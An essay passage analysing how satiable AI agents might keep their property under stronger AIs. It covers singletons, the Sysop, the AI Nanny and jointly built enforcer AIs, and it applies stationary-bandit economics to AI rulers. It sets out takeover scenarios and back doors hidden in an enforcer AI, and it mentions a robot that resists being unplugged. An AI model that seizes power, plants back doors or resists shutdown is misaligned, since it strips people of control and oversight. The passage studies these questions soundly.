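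The Cherokees are a better test. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would let them live on much less land, perhaps a tenth by Assadi's estimate. They would give up the rest in a partly forced sale. Some satiable agents would find this deal acceptable. The Cherokees did take up modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke treaties with them and sent them to Oklahoma.

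Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it gave tribes farther west good reason not to trust the United States, which made the wars against them longer and costlier. If he is right, the precedent did the harm that his theory predicts. But the harm came later and fell largely on other people, and it did not stop the settlers or Jackson.

The clearest case Assadi knows of in which a stronger group gained by taking everything is the British colonization of Tasmania. The Tasmanians had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years and, by his account, had lost much of their technology. They had no government for the British to negotiate with. Colonists killed many of them and removed most of the survivors from their land. Assadi thinks the outcome was so extreme because the gap in power was enormous from the start and the two sides had never shared a system of property.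 He expects AIs to become more powerful than humans slowly, while sharing such a system with them. That would probably help protect humans, though the Cherokees lost their land despite having treaties.

### If one AI pulls ahead

A single AI that can do everything for itself has no reason to respect anyone's property. It has no equals who might take its property in return, and a strike or an economic collapse among the others wouldn't hurt it. Assadi accepts this, and says the same of a well-coordinated group of AIs that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. The Alaska argument, the fear of obsolescence and the threat of a strike therefore depend on no single AI or group getting that far ahead.

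Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster, at 5–10%. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, which speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Assadi thinks r is about as likely as not to have been above 1 in recent years. He expects it to be lower in an explosion, because there would be no time to build many new chips and AIs would have to produce all their own data.

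Without an intelligence explosion, Assadi expects AIs to become useful unevenly. In January 2026 he wrote that the best models could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Such gaps can close quickly, but while they last, AIs need humans and have reason to join the human property system. Assadi thinks they would then be stuck with it. Faster AI progress would leave less time for this to happen.

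Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether one AI will dominate. They add that several AIs might merge, or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. A merger of the strongest AIs would leave a weak one without protection, even if none of them had broken a rule. The others might invite it to join, but it would have little to bargain with.

Assadi told Filan that wars and some expropriation would continue despite the convention. He guessed that the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad would be 5–10% if AIs had property rights and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

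If the convention works, it answers the objection that a protector must become the dominant power. No agent has to be nine times as strong as its strongest rival, and a weak agent needs no guard of its own as long as the strong ones fear each other. But the convention forbids only theft, so an expansionist agent can still outgrow the rest. Suppose four of the five agents are satiable and stay at 20 units, while the fifth invests its 20 units and grows by 10% a year. In the fifteenth year it passes 80 units, more than the other four combined, and no longer has to worry that stealing from them would set a precedent. The envoys from Mytilene said that only equal fear could hold an alliance together. To keep these agents equal, someone would have to be strong enough to limit the fifth's growth.

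## Bostrom's single world authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that only a singleton can protect slow-growing agents from fast-growing ones. A singleton is a world order in which one independent power makes the decisions at the highest level. In the last example above, that power would stop the fifth agent from outgrowing the other four.

Bostrom was writing about people and their descendants, including uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. He does not discuss satiable AIs, but his argument applies to any agent that doesn't put all its resources into growth.

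### Agents with hobbies

Bostrom imagines uploads that start to outsource mental work. One rents a module to do its arithmetic, and another hires a module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing all their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually the economy might consist of highly productive modules, with nobody conscious left to enjoy what they produce. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work.

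Bostrom calls the agents that lose out "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. They spend resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, games and art, whereas fitness-maximizers spend everything on growing and copying themselves.

Eudaemonic and satiable agents both pass up growth that a rival would pursue. But a eudaemonic agent may still want unlimited resources. One that loves art, for example, could fill a galaxy with concert halls, and Bostrom considers it a great loss if fitness-maximizers take that galaxy first. A satiable agent loses nothing when others take resources it has no use for.

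The robot that wants one game of chess a day is eudaemonic only if it is conscious and enjoys the game. A singleton set up to protect eudaemonic agents might therefore not protect the robot, though it would have little reason to harm the robot either. Bostrom regards many non-eudaemonic agents as harmless or useful, and would have the singleton act only against those that leave less room for eudaemonic ones.

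Rivals can outcompete an agent by taking its resources until it dies out, or by leaving its property alone and growing until its share of the world's wealth is close to nothing. Bostrom considers both outcomes disastrous. For a satiable agent, only the first is a disaster in itself, but the second could lead to it, because Bostrom doubts that agents with a shrinking share could prevent expropriation in the long run.

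Suppose a group of satiable agents holds a constant 50 units, while all other agents start with 50 and grow by 5% a year. After 100 years the others hold about 6,575 units, and the satiable agents' share has fallen from half to about 0.75%. They can still do everything they could before. But if everyone can use all their property as force, then under the contest formula the satiable agents would keep less than 1% of their property in a fight with the rest, compared with half at the start.

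### Why a market might not protect them

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would solve the problem. In such a market, those who value hobbies could pay for them with their own money, and courts could protect their property.

Courts may not enforce property rights perfectly. Powerful fitness-maximizers could rob others in a coup or a series of small attacks, or influence governments to pass laws in their favor. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfect enforcement would not stop fitness-maximizers from claiming most of space.

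Agents' values may also change. Some eudaemonic agents might become fitness-maximizers or have offspring that do, and the eudaemonic type will dwindle unless as many change in the other direction. If just 0.1% of satiable agents became expansionist each year and none changed back, only 37% would still be satiable after 1,000 years. Bostrom thinks that digital minds could almost eliminate copying errors, but that learning and self-improvement might still change what they want.

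His third reason is the free-rider problem that also affects a shared guard. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, yet each may leave the expense to the others. This would be less of a problem for satiable agents that care only about their own goals.

Bostrom also considers preventing fitness-maximizers from arising, but rejects this as a complete solution. Some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could if the technology existed. Keeping out every new variant might also require a society that bans experiments and never changes, which he considers undesirable in itself.

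### Joining the winning side

If property rights broke down completely, agents might fight a general war over resources. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents would all be on one side, because alliances would probably mix the two types. He suggests that advanced agents might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps with technology that scans minds and controls motivation. Rival coalitions would then bargain for the support of uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents would end up on the winning side, with allies who could not go back on their commitments.

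The weak can make this bargain only while they have something to offer. If two coalitions that each hold 45 compete for a group that holds 10, recruiting the group raises a coalition's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the coalitions then grow by 5% a year for a century while the group stays at 10, its support adds only about 0.04 percentage points. A satiable agent should therefore bargain early, and it also has to guess correctly who will win.

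The winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, since it could enforce basic laws on all its members and would have no competitors. Bostrom concludes that agents would do better to form a singleton without fighting a war first.

### Why a local protector would fall behind

A protector that ruled only part of the world could tax fitness-maximizers in its territory and support everyone else. But this would reduce its total output, and rival powers without such a policy would grow faster. The competition it had stopped at home would then resume between it and its rivals. Bostrom adds that a protector that foresaw this might cut back its protection long before anyone overran it.

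For example, suppose a protector and its rival each start with 100 units. The rival grows by 5% a year, while providing protection holds the protector's growth to 4%. After 100 years the protector has about 5,050 units and the rival about 13,150, so the protector has 28% of the total. After 200 years it has 13%. A singleton can be inefficient without losing share in this way because it has no rivals.

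Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that two other conditions could keep competition from deciding the future. One is coordination among independent powers without a government over them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored the system themselves and needed no outside enforcer. Countries also cooperated to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

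The other condition is a strong advantage for defense over attack. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farming peoples had no ships that could reach them. If an attack uses up the attacker's force, as in the more hopeful model of theft discussed earlier, a protector needs only a guard as valuable as what it guards, even if the protector's share of the world falls to 13%. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would suffice therefore depends on defense requiring fairly large resources.

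Assadi thinks it is unclear which side future technology will favor. He also points out that a singleton may not last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life. An agent that wants to play chess forever has to account for the risk of a breakup, while a satiable agent whose goals take a century to complete can ignore it.

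### Who pays for the singleton

Bostrom lists several tools a singleton could use. It could tax fitness-maximizers more heavily than eudaemonic agents, subsidize eudaemonic activities and guarantee that everyone's property rights are enforced. It could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own, ban the creation of the most dangerous types, and prevent a race to claim space.

The singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine (the next section discusses machines built for this purpose). In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom writes that a moral code could also count if it were universal and self-enforcing, for instance because it required its followers to favor one another. The convention among AIs of respecting property would be only a step toward a singleton.

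Any singleton that relies on force also needs funding. Suppose it taxes everyone 1% of their holdings each year, and the satiable agents earn just enough to pay the tax and keep their 50 units. At first they pay 0.5 of the 1 unit collected each year. A century later they still pay 0.5, but the total is about 66 units, and the other agents pay more than 99% of it.

This gives the satiable agents a protector with 66 times the budget at no extra cost, but the protector now depends for nearly all its income on the agents it is supposed to restrain. Those agents could threaten to withhold that income, or use their wealth to influence the singleton's laws, as Bostrom fears they would influence an ordinary government's. Giving each agent one vote would help only until the growing agents had made enough copies of themselves to win every election.

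A satiable agent that has retired and has no income does worse. The 1% tax would reduce its group's 50 units to about 18 in a century, which may be less than their goals require. The tax also wouldn't stop their share from shrinking, because it takes the same fraction from everyone, so they would still end up with 0.75% of what the agents hold.

To slow the decline, the singleton would have to tax growth. If it takes four fifths of the other agents' growth, they grow by 1% a year instead of 5%. After 100 years, the other agents hold 135 units and the satiable agents still have 27% of the two groups' total. But the singleton has collected about 341 units, almost twice as much as both groups have together. It could spend this on subsidies, but satiable agents have little use for them. And if the others keep growing by 1% a year, the satiable agents' share still falls below 1% within 500 years.

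A limit on growth would not enrich the singleton, but like arms control, it would require close monitoring and the strength to enforce it.

### An expansionist power under another name

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control taxes and territory throughout its domain. An expansionist agent that had defeated all its rivals would fit this definition. Satiable agents that submitted to it would no longer face many dangerous neighbors, but they would be under the control of one that nobody could resist.

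Agents with limited goals would still gain something from a singleton. Unlike a protector with rivals, a singleton can stop growing without being overtaken. Whether it would stop depends on its goals or on the people who run it.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a "rather minimalist structure" that hardly disturbs the lives of those under it. It could leave people free to experiment and intervene only if some development threatened its constitution. In his 2005 note, he suggests that a superintelligent machine could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, without most inhabitants noticing it much. He warns against assuming that every singleton would resemble large human bureaucracies, including in their tendency to expand their powers.

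This is a reasonable answer to the fear of constant interference, but even a discreet singleton must hold enough strength in reserve to defeat any alliance against it. Bostrom acknowledges the risk that a singleton could turn bad. When a single state turns bad, its people can emigrate, other states can intervene, and more successful societies can inspire reform. None of this would work against a bad singleton, which might also have the surveillance technology to remain in power forever.

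### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He writes about people under governments like those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, which tried to control every part of life, and asks why these governments didn't last longer.

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the system. Caplan rejects the idea that the two systems had become unworkable, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

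He thinks the successors lost faith mainly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could hide these countries from its future leaders by closing its borders. But it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, until its neighbors could overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

A totalitarian world government would have no such dilemma. Its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left.

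Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork. There have been few totalitarian states, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. His qualitative argument is more convincing than the figures because it depends only on the plausible assumption that outside examples and pressure do some good.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than a divided world does. Caplan answered that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger was what it might later become. He also thought no country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. Bostrom considers such a takeover a plausible way for a singleton to form. If he is right, a singleton might not be democratic even at the start.

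Satiable AIs would have different reasons to fear such a government. In Caplan's view, totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power and used the rest to try to remake human nature. A ruler that cared only about staying in power might leave a satiable AI alone indefinitely, but one that wanted to remake its subjects could rewrite the AI's goals, which might be far easier than changing a person's.

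The succession problem might also disappear if the ruler were an AI. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. An AI that doesn't age and keeps its goals would never need a successor.

A singleton would also take away the AI agents' option of moving to another protector. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin makes this argument about people. He values migration because it lets people choose a better government, and objects that nobody could leave a global state. An AI could copy itself to another data center, but it would remain under the singleton's rule.

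### Later replies

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours is less alarmed than Caplan in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. These are serious obstacles for a regime that starts with one country. A singleton that turned bad would already dominate the world and face no outside competition.

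Staying divided may also be dangerous. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, concludes that a form of world government would significantly reduce the risk of human extinction if it emerged. Caplan's 5% therefore must be weighed against other dangers, some of which would also destroy satiable AIs.

Robin Hanson worries that a world government could become incompetent as well as tyrannical. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks whether global governance without competition would decay, as empires and heavily regulated industries have. Such decay would be especially dangerous for agents that had given up their own defenses, because the government might become unable to protect them before they could rebuild those defenses.

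*Beware Competent World Govt* describes the case that came to worry Hanson most, a world government that is good at pursuing bad goals. He had also worried that a world government might ban space colonization. A satiable agent might welcome that ban, since it would keep expansionist rivals from claiming the stars.

Perhaps slow-growing agents could instead protect themselves by behaving like their rivals for a while. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea, which he credits to Paul Christiano, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). An agent with good values could copy whatever its competitors do to gain power, then use that power for its own goals later. But a satiable agent that copied an expansionist one would also have to grow by 5% a year, and protection was supposed to make such defensive accumulation unnecessary.

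Carlsmith doubts that copying would always work. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip-making AI would agree with its rivals not to burn galaxies for slightly faster travel, because it would want to turn the galaxies into paperclips. A locust would have no reason to agree, and a rival could match its speed only by wasting galaxies too.

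Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably need strong limits on competition, at least on competition from locusts. He finds such limits frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. A listener suggested banning only locusts and leaving everyone else free. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if few other kinds of agent were dangerous, but he said one would first have to check the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage.

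A ban on locusts alone would suit Bostrom's minimal singleton, but it would not protect the satiable agents in the earlier example. Their share fell to 0.75% because the others grew by an ordinary 5% a year, which they could do without wasting anything. To protect the satiable agents, a singleton would have to limit growth in general or be so reliable that even a small share was safe.

The singleton's reliability depends on how it works after its founding. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that writing on the long-term future, including Bostrom's, pays too little attention to how institutions steer societies toward or away from disaster. Choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best final outcome. Satiable agents offered a place under a singleton should therefore ask who will fund it in a hundred years, who will be able to change its laws, and how many copies of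 an agent may vote.

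## AI systems designed as protectors

Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine could serve as a singleton, and others have described such machines in more detail. Yudkowsky proposed a guardian for the whole solar system in 2001, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian for the Earth in 2011. Writers in 2025 and 2026 discuss a third design, an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce the agreement.

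| | Sysop | AI Nanny | Jointly built enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Control all matter, but block only actions that break its rules | Watch everyone and prevent dangerous technology | Enforce one agreement |
| Who sets its goals | Programmers give it a general morality, and it works out the rules | Its builders write a fixed list | The parties negotiate them |
| How it ends | No set date | It hands over power within 200 years | The parties can choose |

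Yudkowsky and Goertzel wanted to protect people, so a satiable AI would have to hope that the same protection covered it.

### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent AI with good values that would run all the matter in the solar system, much as an operating system runs a computer. He called it the Sysop and described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do what they liked with their own matter unless they tried to harm someone else. For example, someone who tried to turn their matter into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would get an error message instead.

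He had two reasons for wanting one system instead of many. First, if every new superintelligence ran its own independent community, most of them might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would conquer everyone who didn't already have impregnable defenses. Second, if defenses were impregnable, nobody could stop a ruler who created trillions of victims and tortured them within his own territory.

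Impregnable defenses would protect a satiable AI that owned its hardware, but would trap one that ran on someone else's.

The Sysop would offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Anyone creating a new citizen would have to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to run until the end of the universe. Yudkowsky suggested this minimum to stop people from copying themselves into poverty, but it would also suit a satiable AI well. If the AI counted as a citizen, it would start with everything it needed and a guard that nobody could defeat. However, the rules were for sentient beings, so a chess robot without feelings might only be part of someone's share.

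Yudkowsky accepted that this protector would be the dominant power. He saw no good reason for a well-designed AI not to race to superintelligence and gain as much material power as it could. In his view, people abuse power because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, and an AI would have no such history. Even if he is right, a protector can do great harm without being corrupt, for example if its programmers made a mistake about its values.

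He also thought that programmers shouldn't decide whether to have a Sysop. The AI would create one only if it concluded that the two dangers were real and that a Sysop would help.

Yudkowsky had once favored ruling out even the smallest interference with anyone who didn't consent to it, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should instead act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He thought people could start with a collective system and later choose individual rights, but not the reverse, so any mistake in the rights would be permanent.

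Yudkowsky still liked the idea of an AI that maintained a few simple background rules, though only to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The programmers would have an off switch until they made a final decision to proceed. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

A satiable AI would be less secure under this plan than under the Sysop. The plan starts from the wishes of living humans, who could decide later whether to give citizenship to chimpanzees, and presumably to AIs. Yudkowsky acknowledged that humanity might abandon private property. He also saw a real possibility that a selfish majority would let people torture minds on their own computers, one of the dangers the Sysop was supposed to prevent. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

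### The AI Nanny

Goertzel thought nobody knew how to build what Yudkowsky wanted. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested a more limited machine that would protect people while they worked on the problem. It would be smarter than humans by roughly as much as humans are smarter than apes, and it would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance.

Its builders would give it a fixed list of goals. It would help end disease and scarcity, prevent any technology that threatened its work, and avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly becoming more intelligent, and would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

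Unlike the Sysop, which would stay ahead of its rivals by outgrowing them, the Nanny could not grow quickly and would have to hold everyone else back. Goertzel argued that Omohundro's drives toward power and resources wouldn't apply to the Nanny, because they arise mainly when an AI competes with others of similar strength. But the Nanny's goal of staying ahead for 200 years would require it to treat any AI that approached its abilities as a threat, even a satiable one. Omohundro's argument also doesn't depend on competitors, since his chess robot has a reason to resist being unplugged even if no other robot exists.

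Goertzel acknowledged that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate to install the Nanny, or one party would have to impose it on the rest. He also acknowledged that the builders might secretly make it obey only them. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely, and that the fear of being tortured for the password might also deter them. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

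Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a more basic objection, summarized in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thought the Nanny would be much easier to build because it wouldn't have to preserve its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. Its builders would still have to state those goals correctly, though, and he admitted that he had no perfect way to do this.

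Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. His more recent views are hard to reconcile with either version. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, he said he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, partly because he expected his own group to finish first. He didn't expect a benevolent world government to take charge of AI in the next few years. He also thought that attempts to stop a very powerful AI from growing would fail, and that permanently locking the values of 2026 into it would be dangerous.

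Goertzel now hopes for a decentralized network of AIs that share their thoughts so freely that they are between a society and a single mind. He expects them to cooperate because they can solve more problems that way. A satiable AI that had retired would have little to contribute. When Shapira asked whether the others would have to restrain a member that tried to conquer them, Goertzel answered that nobody can know what a society of superintelligences would be like.

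### An enforcer built by the parties

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent them. In his 2026 essay on property rights, Assadi uses the term "treaty bot" for an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it.

An AI system designed as an enforcer could make promises more credible than a human ruler can. Hobbes's sovereign promises his subjects nothing, and a king who does promise something can change his mind. The parties to an agreement could build the promise into the AI enforcer's goals. For example, they could require it to make sure that a certain satiable agent always keeps 5 units, and forbid it to use force for anything outside the agreement. The parties would not have to rely on the enforcer's goodwill, though it would still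 have to be strong enough to defeat anyone who broke the agreement.

This works only if the enforcer has the goals that the parties agreed on. Assadi warns that one party could secretly build in a weakness or a back door. An agent gains more by corrupting a stronger enforcer. For example, if ten agents each give the enforcer 9 units, an agent with a back door gains control of all 90.

Inspection deters cheating only if agents are punished when caught. Suppose inspectors find 95% of back doors. If they remove each one they find but let the cheating agent try again, the agent has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past them in 20 attempts. If they expel the agent the first time they catch it, that chance is 5%. A weak agent that badly needs protection may be unable to insist on expelling a strong partner.

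A weak agent also may not understand what it is inspecting. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans dealing with superhuman AIs would have this problem, because they could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell whether a proposed one would cheat them. A satiable AI could have the same problem if it stopped improving itself once it had what it needed, while its partners kept improving.

A weak agent would get some help from the rivalry between its stronger partners. None of them wants another to control the enforcer, so they would all look for back doors. But they would have no reason to look for a flaw that harmed only the weak agent, and might even agree to include one. The weak agent could hire another AI to inspect the design, though it would have to trust the inspector. It could also ask for an enforcer simple enough for it to understand, but stronger AIs might easily outwit that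 enforcer.

The weak agent should probably insist on rules that treat everyone alike, such as a rule that the enforcer returns stolen property to whoever held it before. Its partners would then have to test the rule thoroughly for their own sake. They could still hide an exception that applied only to weak agents, but this would be harder than leaving such agents out of the agreement.

### Can a protector be satiable?

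A satiable protector would stop gathering strength once those it protected were safe enough, but near-certain safety requires a very large guard. Under the contest formula, the guard of 90 that keeps 90% of the property against a force of 10 must grow to 990 to keep 99%, and to 9,990 to keep 99.9%. No guard is large enough to keep 100%. A protector whose goal was to make the agents as safe as possible would therefore never stop gathering strength, even if their only rival stopped growing.

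An agent also needs a larger guard if the protection has to last. Suppose the formula gives the chance of surviving a single attack, and the rival attacks once a year. With a guard of 90, the agent has almost no chance of surviving for a century. To have a 90% chance, it needs a guard of about 9,500 for one century and 19,000 for two, and no fixed guard can protect it forever.

The protector also may not know how strong its rivals are. If there is a 1% chance that its rival secretly has 1,000 units instead of 10, the protector needs a guard of about 1,600 units, up from 990, to keep 99% of the property on average. A protector could therefore easily meet both of the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares give for an insatiable goal, which are endless uncertainty and a wish to defend the result forever.

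However, a protector that counts the cost of its own guard has a natural place to stop. Suppose it wants to keep the sum of what thieves take and what it spends on guarding as low as possible. If the property is worth V and the rival's force is G, the best guard is

g = √(V × G) − G

For property worth 1,000 units and a rival of 10, this gives a guard of 90. Thieves still take 100 units, but one more unit of guard would save slightly less than it cost. If the protector values the property a hundred times as much, the best guard is 990. If it values the property infinitely, as it might if the agents' lives were at stake, it never stops adding to the guard. A protector can therefore be satiable, but only if it accepts that some of those it protects will be harmed.

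### Limits on a protector's mandate

The agents could tell the protector to stop adding guard once it can keep 90% of their property safe. They would then lose a tenth of their property in an attack, but satiable agents can plan for this by owning slightly more than they need. An agent that needs 5 units could own 5.6 and still have enough afterwards. Ten such agents would need 6 spare units in total, far fewer than the 900 extra units of guard needed to keep 99%.

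If the formula instead gives the chance of losing everything, the agents could keep backups. If a rival has to attack two copies separately and each attack has a 10% chance of success, its chance of destroying both is 1%. But if the rival grows, the protector must grow in proportion, even if it accepts some risk. The protector also needs the power to inspect possible rivals, since it can't calculate the risk without knowing their strength.

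A fixed budget would stop the protector's growth, but the agents would become less safe as the rival grew. A rival that starts at 10 and grows by 5% a year catches up with a guard of 90 after about 45 years, and the agents then keep only half their property. Someone must also be able to check the protector's spending and stop it from taking more. By Hobbes's reasoning, this overseer needs force of its own. Goertzel's ban on rapid self-improvement needs no overseer because it makes the limit one of the protector's goals, but it works only if the builders get that goal right.

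An expiry date also reduces the guard that the protector needs, judging by the difference between 9,500 units for one century and 19,000 for two. A satiable agent whose goals take a century to complete could accept a 200-year mandate without worrying about what comes next. The robot that wants to play chess forever would depend on the Nanny's successor, which would be more intelligent and would take over its power. The expiry date therefore transfers the concentrated power without reducing it.

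The Nanny's handover date would be more believable than a human ruler's promise to resign, because handing over power would be one of its own goals. But somebody would need the power to build and test a more intelligent successor while the Nanny stopped everyone else from building anything that could threaten it. If people learned how to make a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180 to use it. If they still hadn't learned how after 200 years, Goertzel thought they might launch the Nanny again.

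Preventing rivals from arming greatly reduces the guard needed for near-certain safety. If the protector can hold a rival to 1 unit, a guard of 90 units keeps almost 99% of the agents' property. Keeping 99.9% takes 999 units, about a tenth of what it takes against a rival with 10. But a single failure could do great damage, since a rival that secretly built up 90 units would cut the agents' share to half, possibly before anyone noticed.

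To prevent this, the Nanny would watch the whole world, and the Sysop would control matter directly. Either would have to decide what counts as a weapon, which is difficult when the same computer can play chess or break into another system. A satiable AI with nothing to hide may not mind such oversight. But a protector that knows where all the AI's hardware and backups are can also seize them all at once.

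Combining arms control with a fixed budget would, in theory, solve the problem of growth, because the protector would not need to expand if rivals could not grow. But it would still be far stronger than anyone else and would know what everyone owned. The agents' safety would then depend on whether the protector had any use for their property.

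## What a dominant AI would take from those in its power

A ruler with no concern for its subjects may still leave them part of what they have, if taxing them every year brings in more than seizing everything once. Mancur Olson made this argument about a ruler he called a stationary bandit. If it also holds for AI rulers, satiable agents might be fairly safe under a dominant AI even with no court above it. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has applied the argument to AI, but with humans as the subjects. A satiable AI differs from humans in ways that change several of his results.

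### The stationary bandit

In the 1920s the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang controlled part of China and used his army to suppress the roving bandits there. Warlords taxed heavily, kept much of the money and, unlike the bandits, stayed. Yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why.

A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit, who settles down and keeps other thieves out, can collect again next year, so he gains by leaving people a reason to work. Suppose they produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 20% or 80% then brings in 16 units. The stationary bandit stops at 50%, which brings in 25 units, the most he can collect.

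The tax rate measures the size of the bandit's encompassing interest in his subjects' output. At 50%, he receives half of any increase in output, so he will pay for another road or patrol as long as it raises output by at least twice its cost. His subjects would want him to keep spending until the last unit spent raised output by just one unit. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1998) points out that the bandit still gets more this way than he would by roaming. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though a rancher also slaughters cattle once they are worth more as meat.

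Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximizing business, which Stalin and Mao were not. An AI that wants as many resources as possible may fit Olson's assumption better than they did. The next section describes experiments in which language models play the ruler. But Olson's stationary bandit is expansionist from the start, because he thought autocrats harmed their subjects most through their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains.

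A more hopeful result in this theory comes from Azfar and McGuire (2001), *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. A ruling group with a large enough share of the economy will take nothing from anyone else, because the tax would reduce its own earnings too much. But this assumes that everyone pays the same rate. A dominant AI could exempt itself, so the result might not apply even if the AI produced 90% of all output.

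### Thompson's four cases

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, which humans own. He then makes the humans' position worse step by step. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed an earlier version of the paper as a contribution to a literature that still needs to be built.

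At first, a human government can punish the AI for stealing zinc by taking the zinc back and imposing a fine or cutting off the AI's electricity. If the theft costs humans 10 units and punishing the AI costs 6, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc instead. If punishing it costs 15, they will let the theft go, and the AI steals. Thompson concludes that humans may sensibly tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

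That would be bad for small owners. If a satiable AI had 5 units and a thief took them, a government that applied this rule would not spend 6 units to punish the thief. In a repeated game it might, to deter later thefts, but Thompson's game is played only once.

In the second case, the AI is too strong for any government, but it has equally strong rivals. Each AI has its own territory, and humans can move some of their production between territories. People leave for good if the local AI takes everything but stay if it takes only a part, so a patient AI takes only a part. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

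This market requires a rival that takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Where subjects can't move, rival protectors may fight over them, as in Konrad and Skaperdas's model. A satiable AI may find it easier than a person to move, but it cannot take a data center with it. The threat of leaving may keep the AI's yearly tax down, but it won't deter a ruler that would rather seize the hardware than keep taxing the AI.

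In the third case, humans can't leave, because one AI has no serious rival or because the rivals collude. Each year the AI can buy zinc, tax people or seize everything. It never buys, since taxing brings it more. To compare the other two options, let S be what it gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T the yearly tax. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be its patience: how much a unit next year is worth to it compared with a unit now. Taxing forever is worth

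T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

and seizing is worth

S + ds/(1 − d)

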